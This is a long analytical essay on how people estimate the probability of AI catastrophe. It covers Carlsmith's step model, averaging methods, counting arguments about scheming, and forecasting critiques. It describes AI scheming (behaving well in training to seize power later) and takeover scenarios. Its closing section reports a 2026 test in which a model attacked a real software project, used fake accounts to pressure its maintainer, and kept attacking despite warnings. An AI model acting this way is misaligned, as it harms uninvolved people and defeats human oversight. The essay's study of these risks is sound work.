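| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% |
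| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that would but look attractive anyway | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

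The product is about 5%. Permanent loss of control is enough to count as a catastrophe here, so the last step is unnecessary and the product becomes 5.4%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, so the original figure is mostly of historical interest, but people still argue about the method.

An estimate built from separate steps is much easier to inspect than a single number. A reader who thinks that governments would respond well to early accidents can lower the fourth and fifth figures and see how the result changes. But small differences in the figures for each step can also add up to a large difference in the result. Carlsmith got about 1% with his most optimistic figures and about 40% with his most pessimistic ones. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

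The number of steps also affects the estimate. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but a writer who splits each step in two and, out of ordinary caution, assigns 80% to all twelve gets 7%. Aware of this, Carlsmith tried a three-step version, which again came to about 5%, though he admits that he had got used to the six steps. He warns that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so give later ones too little probability. His total is also a minimum for this kind of catastrophe, because AI could take power without following his steps. Developers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

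Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought his whole approach was backwards. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what it would take to bring about a catastrophe, rather than what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares similarly thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. He used three steps instead of Carlsmith's six and estimated the probability of catastrophe at more than 77%.

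If safety depends on several steps, each one lowers the chance of safety in the same way. In the discussion that Colbourn started, David Johnston put a 99% chance on developers making a commonsense effort to keep AI controllable, 65% on no sudden change defeating that effort, and 70% on politics then producing an acceptable result. Multiplying these gives a 45% chance of a good outcome. Johnston thought there were some other routes to a good outcome, counted bad outcomes of every kind, and asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Even so, someone who gives every step a high probability can reach a fairly alarming conclusion by multiplying the steps to safety instead of the steps to catastrophe.

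Blake and Colbourn never agreed on which hypothesis to treat as the default. Blake thought that most specific hypotheses are wrong and that "AI will relentlessly pursue a goal" is a specific hypothesis, while Colbourn thought the specific hypothesis was that AI won't do this. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can't settle the disagreement, because someone has to decide what the steps are first.

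The formula from *Probing the Improbable* can take account of doubts about the chain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's six steps describe the danger poorly. His 5% estimate then rises to 9.5% if the risk in that case is 20%, and falls to 3.8% if it is 1%. Doubt about the model can therefore move an estimate of this size in either direction. An estimate has to be close to zero for almost any error to raise it.

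A chain of this sort gives little support to estimates close to zero. For six steps to yield one in a million, they would have to average 10% each. A sceptic would have to reject each of Carlsmith's claims with some confidence, including the first two, that people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to. The sceptic may be able to justify some of those figures, but would need to know a good deal about AI.

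### Which average to use

Later in 2022 a health economist tried to show that Carlsmith's method, done properly, gives a much lower risk than people supposed. The economist was entering a prize contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, for essays that might change its views on AI. Sandberg and Ord, who co-wrote the collider paper, had claimed in a 2018 paper with Eric Drexler to "dissolve" the puzzle of why nobody has detected alien civilisations. The economist proposed to dissolve AI risk in the same way.

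The essay adapted Carlsmith's steps to ask how likely people are to lose control of AGI permanently if someone builds it. Forty-two readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic answered a survey, and their answers to the same step often differed enormously. A computer then multiplied together one randomly chosen answer for each step, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%. The essay's overall summary of them was 1.6%.

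Low answers have more influence on a product than high ones. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that, because even an answer of 100% would leave it at 1.3%. So when people are very unsure about each step, many of the products will be tiny. This effect is real and easy to overlook, but most of the fall to 1.6% came from the way the essay averaged the 5,000 results.

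A case with two possible worlds makes the difference clear. In one world the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, in the other it is 30%, and the two are equally likely. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is about 15%. The essay used the geometric mean of odds, which means turning each probability into odds, multiplying them, taking the square root (for two numbers) and turning the result back into a probability:

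> √(0.001001 × 0.4286) ≈ 0.0207, or a probability of about 2%

If 1,000 planets each had a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and another 1,000 each had a 30% risk, about 301 of the 2,000 would be lost, or 15%. An insurer who didn't know which planets were which, and charged them all for a 2% risk, would collect only enough to cover 40 losses. The arithmetic mean, 15%, is therefore the right one for anyone who wants to know how likely catastrophe is but is unsure which of the two risks our world faces.

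Readers of the essay said so at the time. One imagined a fair coin that decides which of two other coins to flip, one landing heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The chance of heads is 50%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is also 50% here, because the two chances are equally far from 50%, but with chances of 0.1% and 30% the two means differ. Another reader pointed out that the essay contradicted itself. It gave a total risk of 1.6% but also a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk was above 35%, and those worlds alone make the total risk at least 2.7% (0.076 × 35%).

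The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's answers to one question. If one forecaster says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000, almost the same as if the second had said zero. The geometric mean is about 1 in 10,000, halfway between them in orders of magnitude. Many people who combine forecasts prefer it for that reason, although Ord, among others, has argued against it.

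The essay's 42 answers were opinions, so its author had some grounds for using the geometric mean. But then the spread of results describes how much people disagree, and it is unclear why having half the results in the low range should mean an even chance of living in a low-risk world. One critic pointed out that all 42 people would have answered 50% if they had been certain that the risk was 50%, or if they had all been torn evenly between 1% and 99%, so the two views could not have been told apart from the survey answers.

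Mixing different people's answers causes another problem, because it treats the steps as unrelated. Suppose one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. The first thinks the risk is one in a million and the second thinks it is 94%, so their average is 47%. If a computer picks at random between their answers at each step, the average product is less than 3%, since it will nearly always pick up a few of the 10% answers along the way. The effect in the actual survey was smaller but still large. The same 42 responses give five different results:

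| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | About 17% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the arithmetic mean | About 10% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | About 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

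The author conceded that whether the essay should change the Future Fund's estimate depended mainly on the choice of average, but thought that the spread of results mattered more than any average. That is partly right. Suppose a homeowner hears that local houses have about a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and then learns that the real figure is 50% for those wired by a bad electrician named Smith and 1% for the rest. The homeowner should find out who did the wiring before spending heavily on insurance. In the same way, if AI is either very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all, research that could show which is true would be very valuable. Until the homeowner finds out, though, the chance of a fire is still the arithmetic mean of the two figures, weighted by the share of houses that Smith wired.

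The choice still makes a large difference to published estimates. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from 2026, works through a chain of eleven claims about AI and gets a 42.22% chance of doom. The author then averages this with 0.88%, superforecasters' median estimate in a recent survey for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight produces 17.42%. A year earlier, the same author had adjusted a chain result of 37.5% to 3.38%, and most of the rise since then came from a change in the adjustment method. The author calls the 60% largely arbitrary and mentions a logarithmic adjustment as an alternative. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 5%.

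## The argument that ignorance makes catastrophe likely

Alexander's reply to Cowen rules out unsupported very low estimates, but it leaves room for almost any other. The AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco goes further in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, arguing that in some undertakings, not understanding what one is doing is itself a reason to expect failure. Felix reasons the same way when he worries because companies can't predict what they are building.

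### Default success and default failure

Modern airliners rarely crash. When one does, Langosco writes, it is often because several independent things went wrong at once, such as bad weather, a communication failure and a pilot who didn't follow the checklist. A new computer program, by contrast, usually crashes the first time its author runs it, and fixing the bug may not help because a second bug can crash the program by itself. Flying is a default-success case, and writing an unfamiliar program is a default-failure case. Langosco expects default failure when people try something for the first time, as with a test rocket, and when a competent adversary is trying to break what they have built, as in computer security. He thinks advanced AI fits both descriptions.

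Suppose a keypad accepts 10,000 codes, and a visitor who has no idea what any of them does enters one at random. If one code opens the door and the rest set off the alarm, she has a 99.99% chance of setting off the alarm. She is just as ignorant if one code sets off the alarm and the rest open the door, but then her chance of setting it off is 0.01%.

In a discussion Langosco presents as typical, Alice gives a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe and Bob calls it overconfident. Langosco answers that Alice may be just as uncertain as Bob. Alice thinks a good outcome depends on getting unfamiliar things right, so she sees people's poor record of predicting new technology as bad news. Bob would do better to give her a concrete reason for hope, such as a reason to expect countries to delay building AGI for forty years while researchers learn to control it.

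Langosco's main analogy is a company's software security manager who believes the system is almost certainly insecure. A colleague objects that the manager doesn't completely understand the system and so might be wrong. The manager can agree without feeling any safer, since people who don't understand a system will struggle to protect it.

But "you might be wrong" can mean two things. The manager may be wrong about how attackers will get in, which is no comfort, or wrong that the system has a serious hole at all, which would be good news. Security managers can often dismiss the second possibility because they have seen so many systems broken into, but nobody has that kind of experience with superhuman AI. One commenter on the essay compared the danger to a bomb made from a chemical that so far exists only in theory. The doubt is whether anyone can make the chemical and whether it would react,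 not whether the bomb would be easy to defuse.

Langosco accepts that uncertainty about particular questions can be a reason for hope. He doubts that governments will delay advanced AI by more than ten years, but he is more hopeful than if he were sure they would do nothing. He is less hopeful because he doesn't know what the first AI to surpass people at scientific research will be like, and a safety plan that assumes a particular kind of AI will probably not fit the one that arrives. He would rather people attach their doubts to specific parts of their reasoning than let general doubt move every estimate towards 0%, 50% or 100%.

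### From 99% to 90%

Langosco sketches how someone might reach a P(doom) of 90%. Almost every scenario this person can imagine ends in extinction, so within their model of the future the probability is 99%. They grant that the model is almost certainly wrong, but they think most technical surprises would make matters worse, because safety researchers would have prepared for something else. Langosco doesn't think these numbers are crazy, but they are not his own, and he does not put P(doom) above 90%.

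A few surprises would lower the risk. Regulation might delay AGI by ten years, researchers might get much better at working out what goes on inside AI systems, or scientists in general might start to take the danger seriously. No single surprise of this kind is likely, but the person gives all of them together a probability of about 10%, which brings the estimate of catastrophe down to 90%. Langosco calls this adjustment "sketchy" and says it could reasonably be larger or smaller.

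The result depends mostly on the claim that surprises are usually bad. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is wrong. The formula in *Probing the Improbable* then gives a total risk of 90% only if the risk is still 89% when the model is wrong. Someone who uses the same model and doubts it equally, but puts that second risk at 40%, gets a total of 46%.

Langosco also argues that 90% is not much bolder than 30%, because the starting estimate for extinction through a new technology is close to zero. The odds formula partly supports him. Going from 0.1% to 30% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 430, while going from 30% to 90% takes another factor of 21. Anyone at 30% has therefore accepted most of the case. But 21 is still a large factor, and it requires new evidence, because repeating the argument that got someone to 30% adds nothing.

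His example of a justified confident prediction is Covid-19. People who said in February 2020 that there was a 90% chance of disaster were right. They got most of the details wrong, but they didn't need them because they knew that the virus spread from person to person and killed some of those who caught it.

### Many routes to ruin

Nate Soares argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity survives in only a narrow range of them. He was responding to people who thought he believed that only a narrow range led to catastrophe. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin. Soares lists more than a dozen things that have to go right. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to make its AI safe, researchers have to see every lethal problem in time to solve it, and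 managers under great pressure have to tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

A long list of requirements can make survival look less likely than it is, because if humanity meets one requirement, it may be more likely to meet the others. Suppose there are fifteen requirements and a 30% chance that humanity is highly competent. If it is, it has a 99% chance of meeting each requirement. If not, it has a 70% chance of meeting each one. The average chance per requirement is about 79%, and multiplying that average by itself for all fifteen gives a survival probability below 3%. The correct figure is 26%, because a highly competent humanity would probably meet all fifteen.

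Soares concedes that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, partly because the American government, by his account, banned private Covid testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. His pessimism on this point comes from evidence about institutions, not from ignorance, though others may draw a different lesson from the pandemic. As a commenter pointed out, his list leaves out a premise he takes for granted, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

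The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reaches a much lower estimate by listing things that could save humanity. There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent AI, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe, a 70% chance that better methods do, a 60% chance that people shut it down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that it can't defeat humanity. Each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. A takeover happens only if all five fail:

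> 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), a reply by an alignment researcher, objects that catastrophe could come about in other ways. People might use an obedient AI to commit atrocities, to which Bentham's Bulldog assigns a separate 8% probability, or they might gradually lose influence to machines that outcompete them. The reply adds that unknown dangers could prevent people from staying in charge, just as unknown obstacles could prevent AI from taking over.

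Soares thinks any one of many possible failures would be enough for ruin, while Bentham's Bulldog thinks any one of five possible successes would be enough for survival. Someone who knew nothing about AI could not choose between these views.

### Predicting the outcome without the details

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that such an unfamiliar future must be unpredictable by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls". The review *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their lottery example: nobody can predict which numbers a person will choose or which numbers will win, but "all that uncertainty adds up to a very strong prediction" that the ticket will lose. Similarly, nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but the ice will melt. In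 much of physics, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead". They consider human extinction through superhuman AI an easy call too.

An outcome can be nearly certain even when every specific path to it is improbable, as with Cowen's unlikely scenarios. But people can confidently predict that a lottery ticket will lose or that ice will melt because they know roughly how many tickets lose and have often seen ice melt. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that almost all paths from superhuman AI lead to extinction. The reviewer agrees with them that AI will greatly surpass people and could defeat them, but is less persuaded that it would choose to. The book also gives an example of an easy call that turned out wrong. Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

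*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in seizing power, or how the world will change before such an AI exists. By then, for example, cheap AI models might be watching more powerful ones for signs of malice, and visible accidents might have led governments to act. Kraus thinks near-certainty of doom is premature, but that it is also far too early for sceptics to declare victory, since "uncertainty cuts both ways".

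The comparison with first attempts also may not settle much because engineers can learn from failures, as they do when test rockets blow up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers can only test their safety methods on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time on AI that could. Kraus answers that they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the two kinds of AI. If AI improves gradually, early failures may be small enough to learn from, and the high failure rate of first attempts would be much less worrying.

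### Counting possible goals

One argument that catastrophe is likely starts from the number of goals a superintelligent AI could have. That number is enormous, and only a tiny share of the goals are compatible with human survival. So unless there is good reason to think that training will produce one of the few safe goals, the AI will probably end up with an unsafe one. The step from "most goals" to "probably" relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal credence when the evidence does not distinguish between them.

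The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses a version of this argument to explain why an AI would pursue anything except what its developers trained it to pursue. Suppose someone trains an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI became more capable.

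The supplement compares this with evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but did not make them want as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares asked in an online poll whether people would pay $1 for a million children to each carry one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 children. About 49% said no, though the two authors advise against taking the poll too seriously. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) objects that the book relies on this analogy and offers no testable theory. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution to check how it was going.

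Carlsmith gives a more specific version of the argument, about AI systems that behave well in training so that they can seize power later. He argues that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme in this way, while an honest AI would need fairly specific goals to do equally well in training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about something researchers can check.

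Their example is a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right is therefore:

> 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these ways give nonsense on new problems. One chosen at random would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 tries. If counting them were a good guide to what training produces, the network would have memorised the 992 sums and learned nothing about addition, but it learned to answer new ones. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that do well in training and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't choose at random from everything that fits.

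Belrose and Pope conclude that people should assign a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less to scheming emerging spontaneously. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify so low a figure, but they also offer other evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reason to think scheming less likely, but it seems too weak to justify 99.9% confidence that scheming won't emerge. AI could also cause a catastrophe without scheming.

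The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they should have counted the settings of a network's adjustable numbers, because many settings can produce the same behaviour. In a tiny network with ten on-off switches, for example, a simple rule that fixes three switches leaves seven free, so 128 settings produce it. A complicated rule that fixes eight leaves two free, so only four settings produce it. A random setting is therefore 32 times as likely to give the simple rule as the complicated one. Researchers who count settings should expect networks to learn simple patterns such as addition, which is what happens.

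In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that this way of counting still gives a bad result for goals. Real addition is simpler than a table of arbitrary answers, but helpfulness is not especially simple compared with other goals. An AI that understood its own training could also pursue almost any goal by giving the right answers until it no longer had to. Byrnes concedes that this assumes the AI is capable of long-term deception. He agrees that if there are other reasons to rule that out, counting goals is negligible evidence of doom.

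Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those rounds. Both sides can use this result, because the AI learned the wrong goal but was easy to correct once someone had noticed. Noticing would be much harder with an AI that could hide its goal.

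In 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* called the count an argument from ignorance whose answer depends on how one describes the possibilities. A reader replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any description, unless someone deliberately builds them in. The author answered that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not very hard for a selection process to favour legs. Nobody really knows how hard it is to set up training that similarly favours sparing humanity.

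In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges (2026) likens the argument to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modifies what already works, and AI developers likewise start from earlier systems and from text that people wrote. Gyges thinks things would go very wrong only if researchers badly misjudged how big a step they had taken or how well they understood their existing systems. But pessimists expect such a misjudgment. The disagreement is about how well developers understand what they are making, and the size of the space of goals doesn't settle it.

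### Where the default comes from

Readers of Langosco's essay raised a similar difficulty. One could not see how anyone could reach "default failure" without a model of how AI will behave, and pointed out that the two sides disagree about that model. Without one, the reader could perhaps accept even odds. Langosco replied that he had not meant to call AI a default-failure case without details and reasons.

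The reader then restated the objection more carefully, saying that a very high risk estimate would obviously be justified if past accidents were a good guide to existential catastrophe, but Bob doubts that they are, and the essay does not address his doubt. Langosco agreed that the essay shouldn't by itself convince a sceptic that P(doom) is high, since it leaves out the arguments for treating AI as a case where failure is the default. Another commenter listed some claims those arguments would have to establish, including that AI will make and follow long-term plans and that developers won't get several chances to correct it.

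Langosco's concession limits what Felix can conclude. Someone at the keypad can't work out whether most codes open the door or set off the alarm just from not knowing what any particular code does. If she is unsure, she has to average over both possibilities. If Felix thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is a default-failure case with a 90% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance that it is a default-success case with a 1% risk, his estimate should be about 28%. That is far above Nora's estimate, but it depends mainly on the 30% figure, which he needs evidence about AI to support. To reach 90% overall, he would have to be certain that AI is a default-failure case.

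### Sempere's doubts about very high estimates

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks it is probably a mistake to put the chance of AI catastrophe within our lifetimes at 70% or 80%. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) estimates it at about 10%. He doubts the higher figures partly because a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for danger, while nobody has put the same effort into the case against. People who find the idea absurd usually move on to something else without working out a strong rebuttal. Newcomers therefore compare polished arguments for danger with improvised objections, and find the polished arguments more convincing even if they are wrong.

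A fellow forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics, which has far more full-time defenders than full-time critics. The forecaster also noted that defenders of evolution, who are right, have compiled long lists of replies to creationists. When a debate is lopsided, the impression that one side keeps winning deserves less weight, but that doesn't suggest the side is wrong. The imbalance has probably shrunk since 2023, now that critics such as Belrose, Pope, Narayanan and Kapoor have written at length.

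Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. He gives the example of a tax on the value of land, which may do economic damage because somebody has to work out what the land is worth without the buildings on it. The seemingly airtight argument that the tax is harmless misses this step, and reasons only that nobody can make more land, so taxing it can't discourage production. Sempere suspects that arguments about AI could have similar hidden flaws, especially those about events decades ahead. Many of the arguments that first persuaded him were about imagined machines that did not much resemble the systems researchers later built. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be very dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the next few decades, when the same dangers might first appear in milder forms.

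These doubts count most against near-certainty, because a chain of reasoning has to be very reliable to support an estimate of 95%. Sempere says that unknown factors should pull an estimate towards 50%, and that the pull should be stronger for higher estimates. Langosco would answer that this depends on what the unknown factors are, and that most technical surprises would be bad. Neither can support his view by pointing to uncertainty alone.

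Sempere admits he was largely arguing against his own earlier beliefs. Some of his distrust comes from a rationality camp for young people he was involved with, and from people in the same circle who, in his view, went to great lengths to convince others that AI is important. He doesn't think the gap between his 10% and higher estimates matters much in practice, though it does make him somewhat keener on precautions such as bunkers, which might also protect people from dangers nobody has thought of.

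## The view that no number is justified

Sempere distrusts the case for high estimates but still offers a number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a July 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, argue that forecasts of human extinction through AI are too unreliable for public policy and mislead the officials who use them. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them privately. But they think a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an adequate explanation unless the forecaster can show how they arrived at it.

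A forecaster might estimate a probability from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on whom they count as similar, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

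A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and he assumes that the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Scientists can similarly estimate the risk from asteroids. They can work out how often large impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

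The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates among the AI experts were at least a hundred times as large as low estimates among the superforecasters, even after months of discussion. The participants' written explanations contained much the same speculation that anyone might come up with.

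Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem with allowing for model uncertainty. No model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk of catastrophe if it is, so a forecaster who follows the advice in *Probing the Improbable* has to guess. The 5% in the earlier example of the sceptic's argument is a guess, and any smaller figure would be too.

### How long it takes to expose a bad forecaster

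People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a prediction but has a good record. Two common ways to measure that record are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

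| Forecast | Brier score if the event doesn't happen | Brier score if it does | Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | Logarithmic score if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | −13.8 |

Someone who says 1% about an event with a one-in-a-million chance will nearly always lose only 0.0001 or 0.01 points, depending on the scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard such a small loss is to notice. Two forecasters answer separate lists of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability, but one always reports it while the other never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions the forecasters must answer before there is a 95% chance that the first has the better average score.

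The cautious forecaster loses points only on questions with a true probability below 1%, which make up a hundredth of the list. Averaged over the whole list, the loss is about 0.000025 points per question under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.3 points. Luck averages out as the list grows, but slowly, because a list must be a hundred times as long to reduce its effect to a tenth. If the lowest forecast is 0.01, the number of questions needed is roughly:

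> Logarithmic score: 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million
>
> Brier score: 1 ÷ 0.01⁶ = 1 trillion

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one can detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks, because doing so would take more forecasts than anyone will ever make. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1% may have a better record than one who puts it at one in a million, and the 1% estimate may still be too high by a factor of ten thousand.

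Their numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get a luckier list. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. A critic who looked only at the unlikely events would need even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

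So people can detect exaggerated estimates, at least on subjects with hundreds of settled questions about unlikely events. But no one has 300 settled questions that resemble extinction through AI, and skill on other subjects may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would prepare for them.

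They also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because someone who says 0% about an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. They think a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk will therefore choose a number near the top of the plausible range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under either method, the report with the best expected score is 0.5%. That is high in the range, but the scoring rule isn't exaggerating the risk, because 0.5% is the arithmetic mean, which is the right average here, as it was for the insurer's planets.

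### Evidence that fits both theories

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the evidence about AI won't gradually bring everyone to the same estimate. If it did, forecasters' records would matter less. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches get roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The risk of extinction by asteroid is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and each new observation narrows the estimate. The risk from AI is non-canonical because people disagree about what would cause the catastrophe.

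Suppose one theory holds that AI will remain safe, and another that it will turn on people once it becomes capable enough. So far AI has become more capable and hasn't killed everyone, as both theories predict. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and by the odds formula another year without catastrophe doesn't change anyone's estimate. The author says that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle which theory is right.

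Years without a catastrophe count against a theory unless it places the danger beyond a level that AI hasn't reached. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% every year, the probability of getting through ten years would be about 60%, and of getting through a hundred about 0.6%, so quiet years would eventually discredit a theory that proposed that rate. They don't discredit the theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to be unable to kill everyone until it is much stronger.

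The essay also suggests why people start from such different priors. Many people think that simpler theories deserve more credence. One way to make this exact is to write each theory as a computer program and halve its prior for every extra binary digit in the program. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If the theory of doom is ten digits shorter than its rival in one language and ten digits longer in another, the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of doom in the first language and 1,024 to 1 against it in the second.

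The author compares Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI to one such language and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's to another. Bostrom has likened building superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient. The author acknowledges that nobody actually calculates priors this way, but Blake and Colbourn did something similar when each insisted that the other's hypothesis was the specific one that needed an argument.

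New evidence can even move people's estimates further apart. In the essay's example, a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. Some people conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's control over it, and raise their estimates of catastrophe. Others expect the scare to lead to regulation in time, and lower theirs. If enough of the evidence is like this, the two groups may never agree.

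The author adds that no finite stretch of history can prove that a loss of control is permanent, because people might still recover power later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" has to stop at some point and will get some of them wrong. This is Greaves's worry in mathematical form, but it makes little practical difference, because few people would change their estimates much if "permanent" became "for at least a thousand years".

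The weakest part of the essay is its assumption that the rival theories fit today's evidence equally well. Each theory depends on claims about how training works and how companies behave, and researchers can test some of these claims now. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in their video game, for instance, they learned something about how easily an AI picks up the wrong goal. The author partly concedes this by proposing that rivals agree in advance on an event that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power by itself, and on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates.

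### An attack during a test in July 2026

Nobody had made such an agreement before the summer of 2026, when a suitable event occurred. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several of them a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off.

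The facts of this incident are consistent with both a pessimistic and an optimistic account. A pessimist can see it as a small version of the feared catastrophe, since an AI given a harmless goal deceived and attacked a stranger to reach it. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* has "Rogue Hacker AIs" in its headline, though it also praises AISI's report and asks why there wasn't better monitoring. An optimist can point out that the testers had removed the usual protections, that they found the problem and published it, and that other laboratories can now guard against it.

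The follow-up research was more informative than the incident. In its first report, in August, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional test. If it had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with all sixteen, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although when asked separately it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

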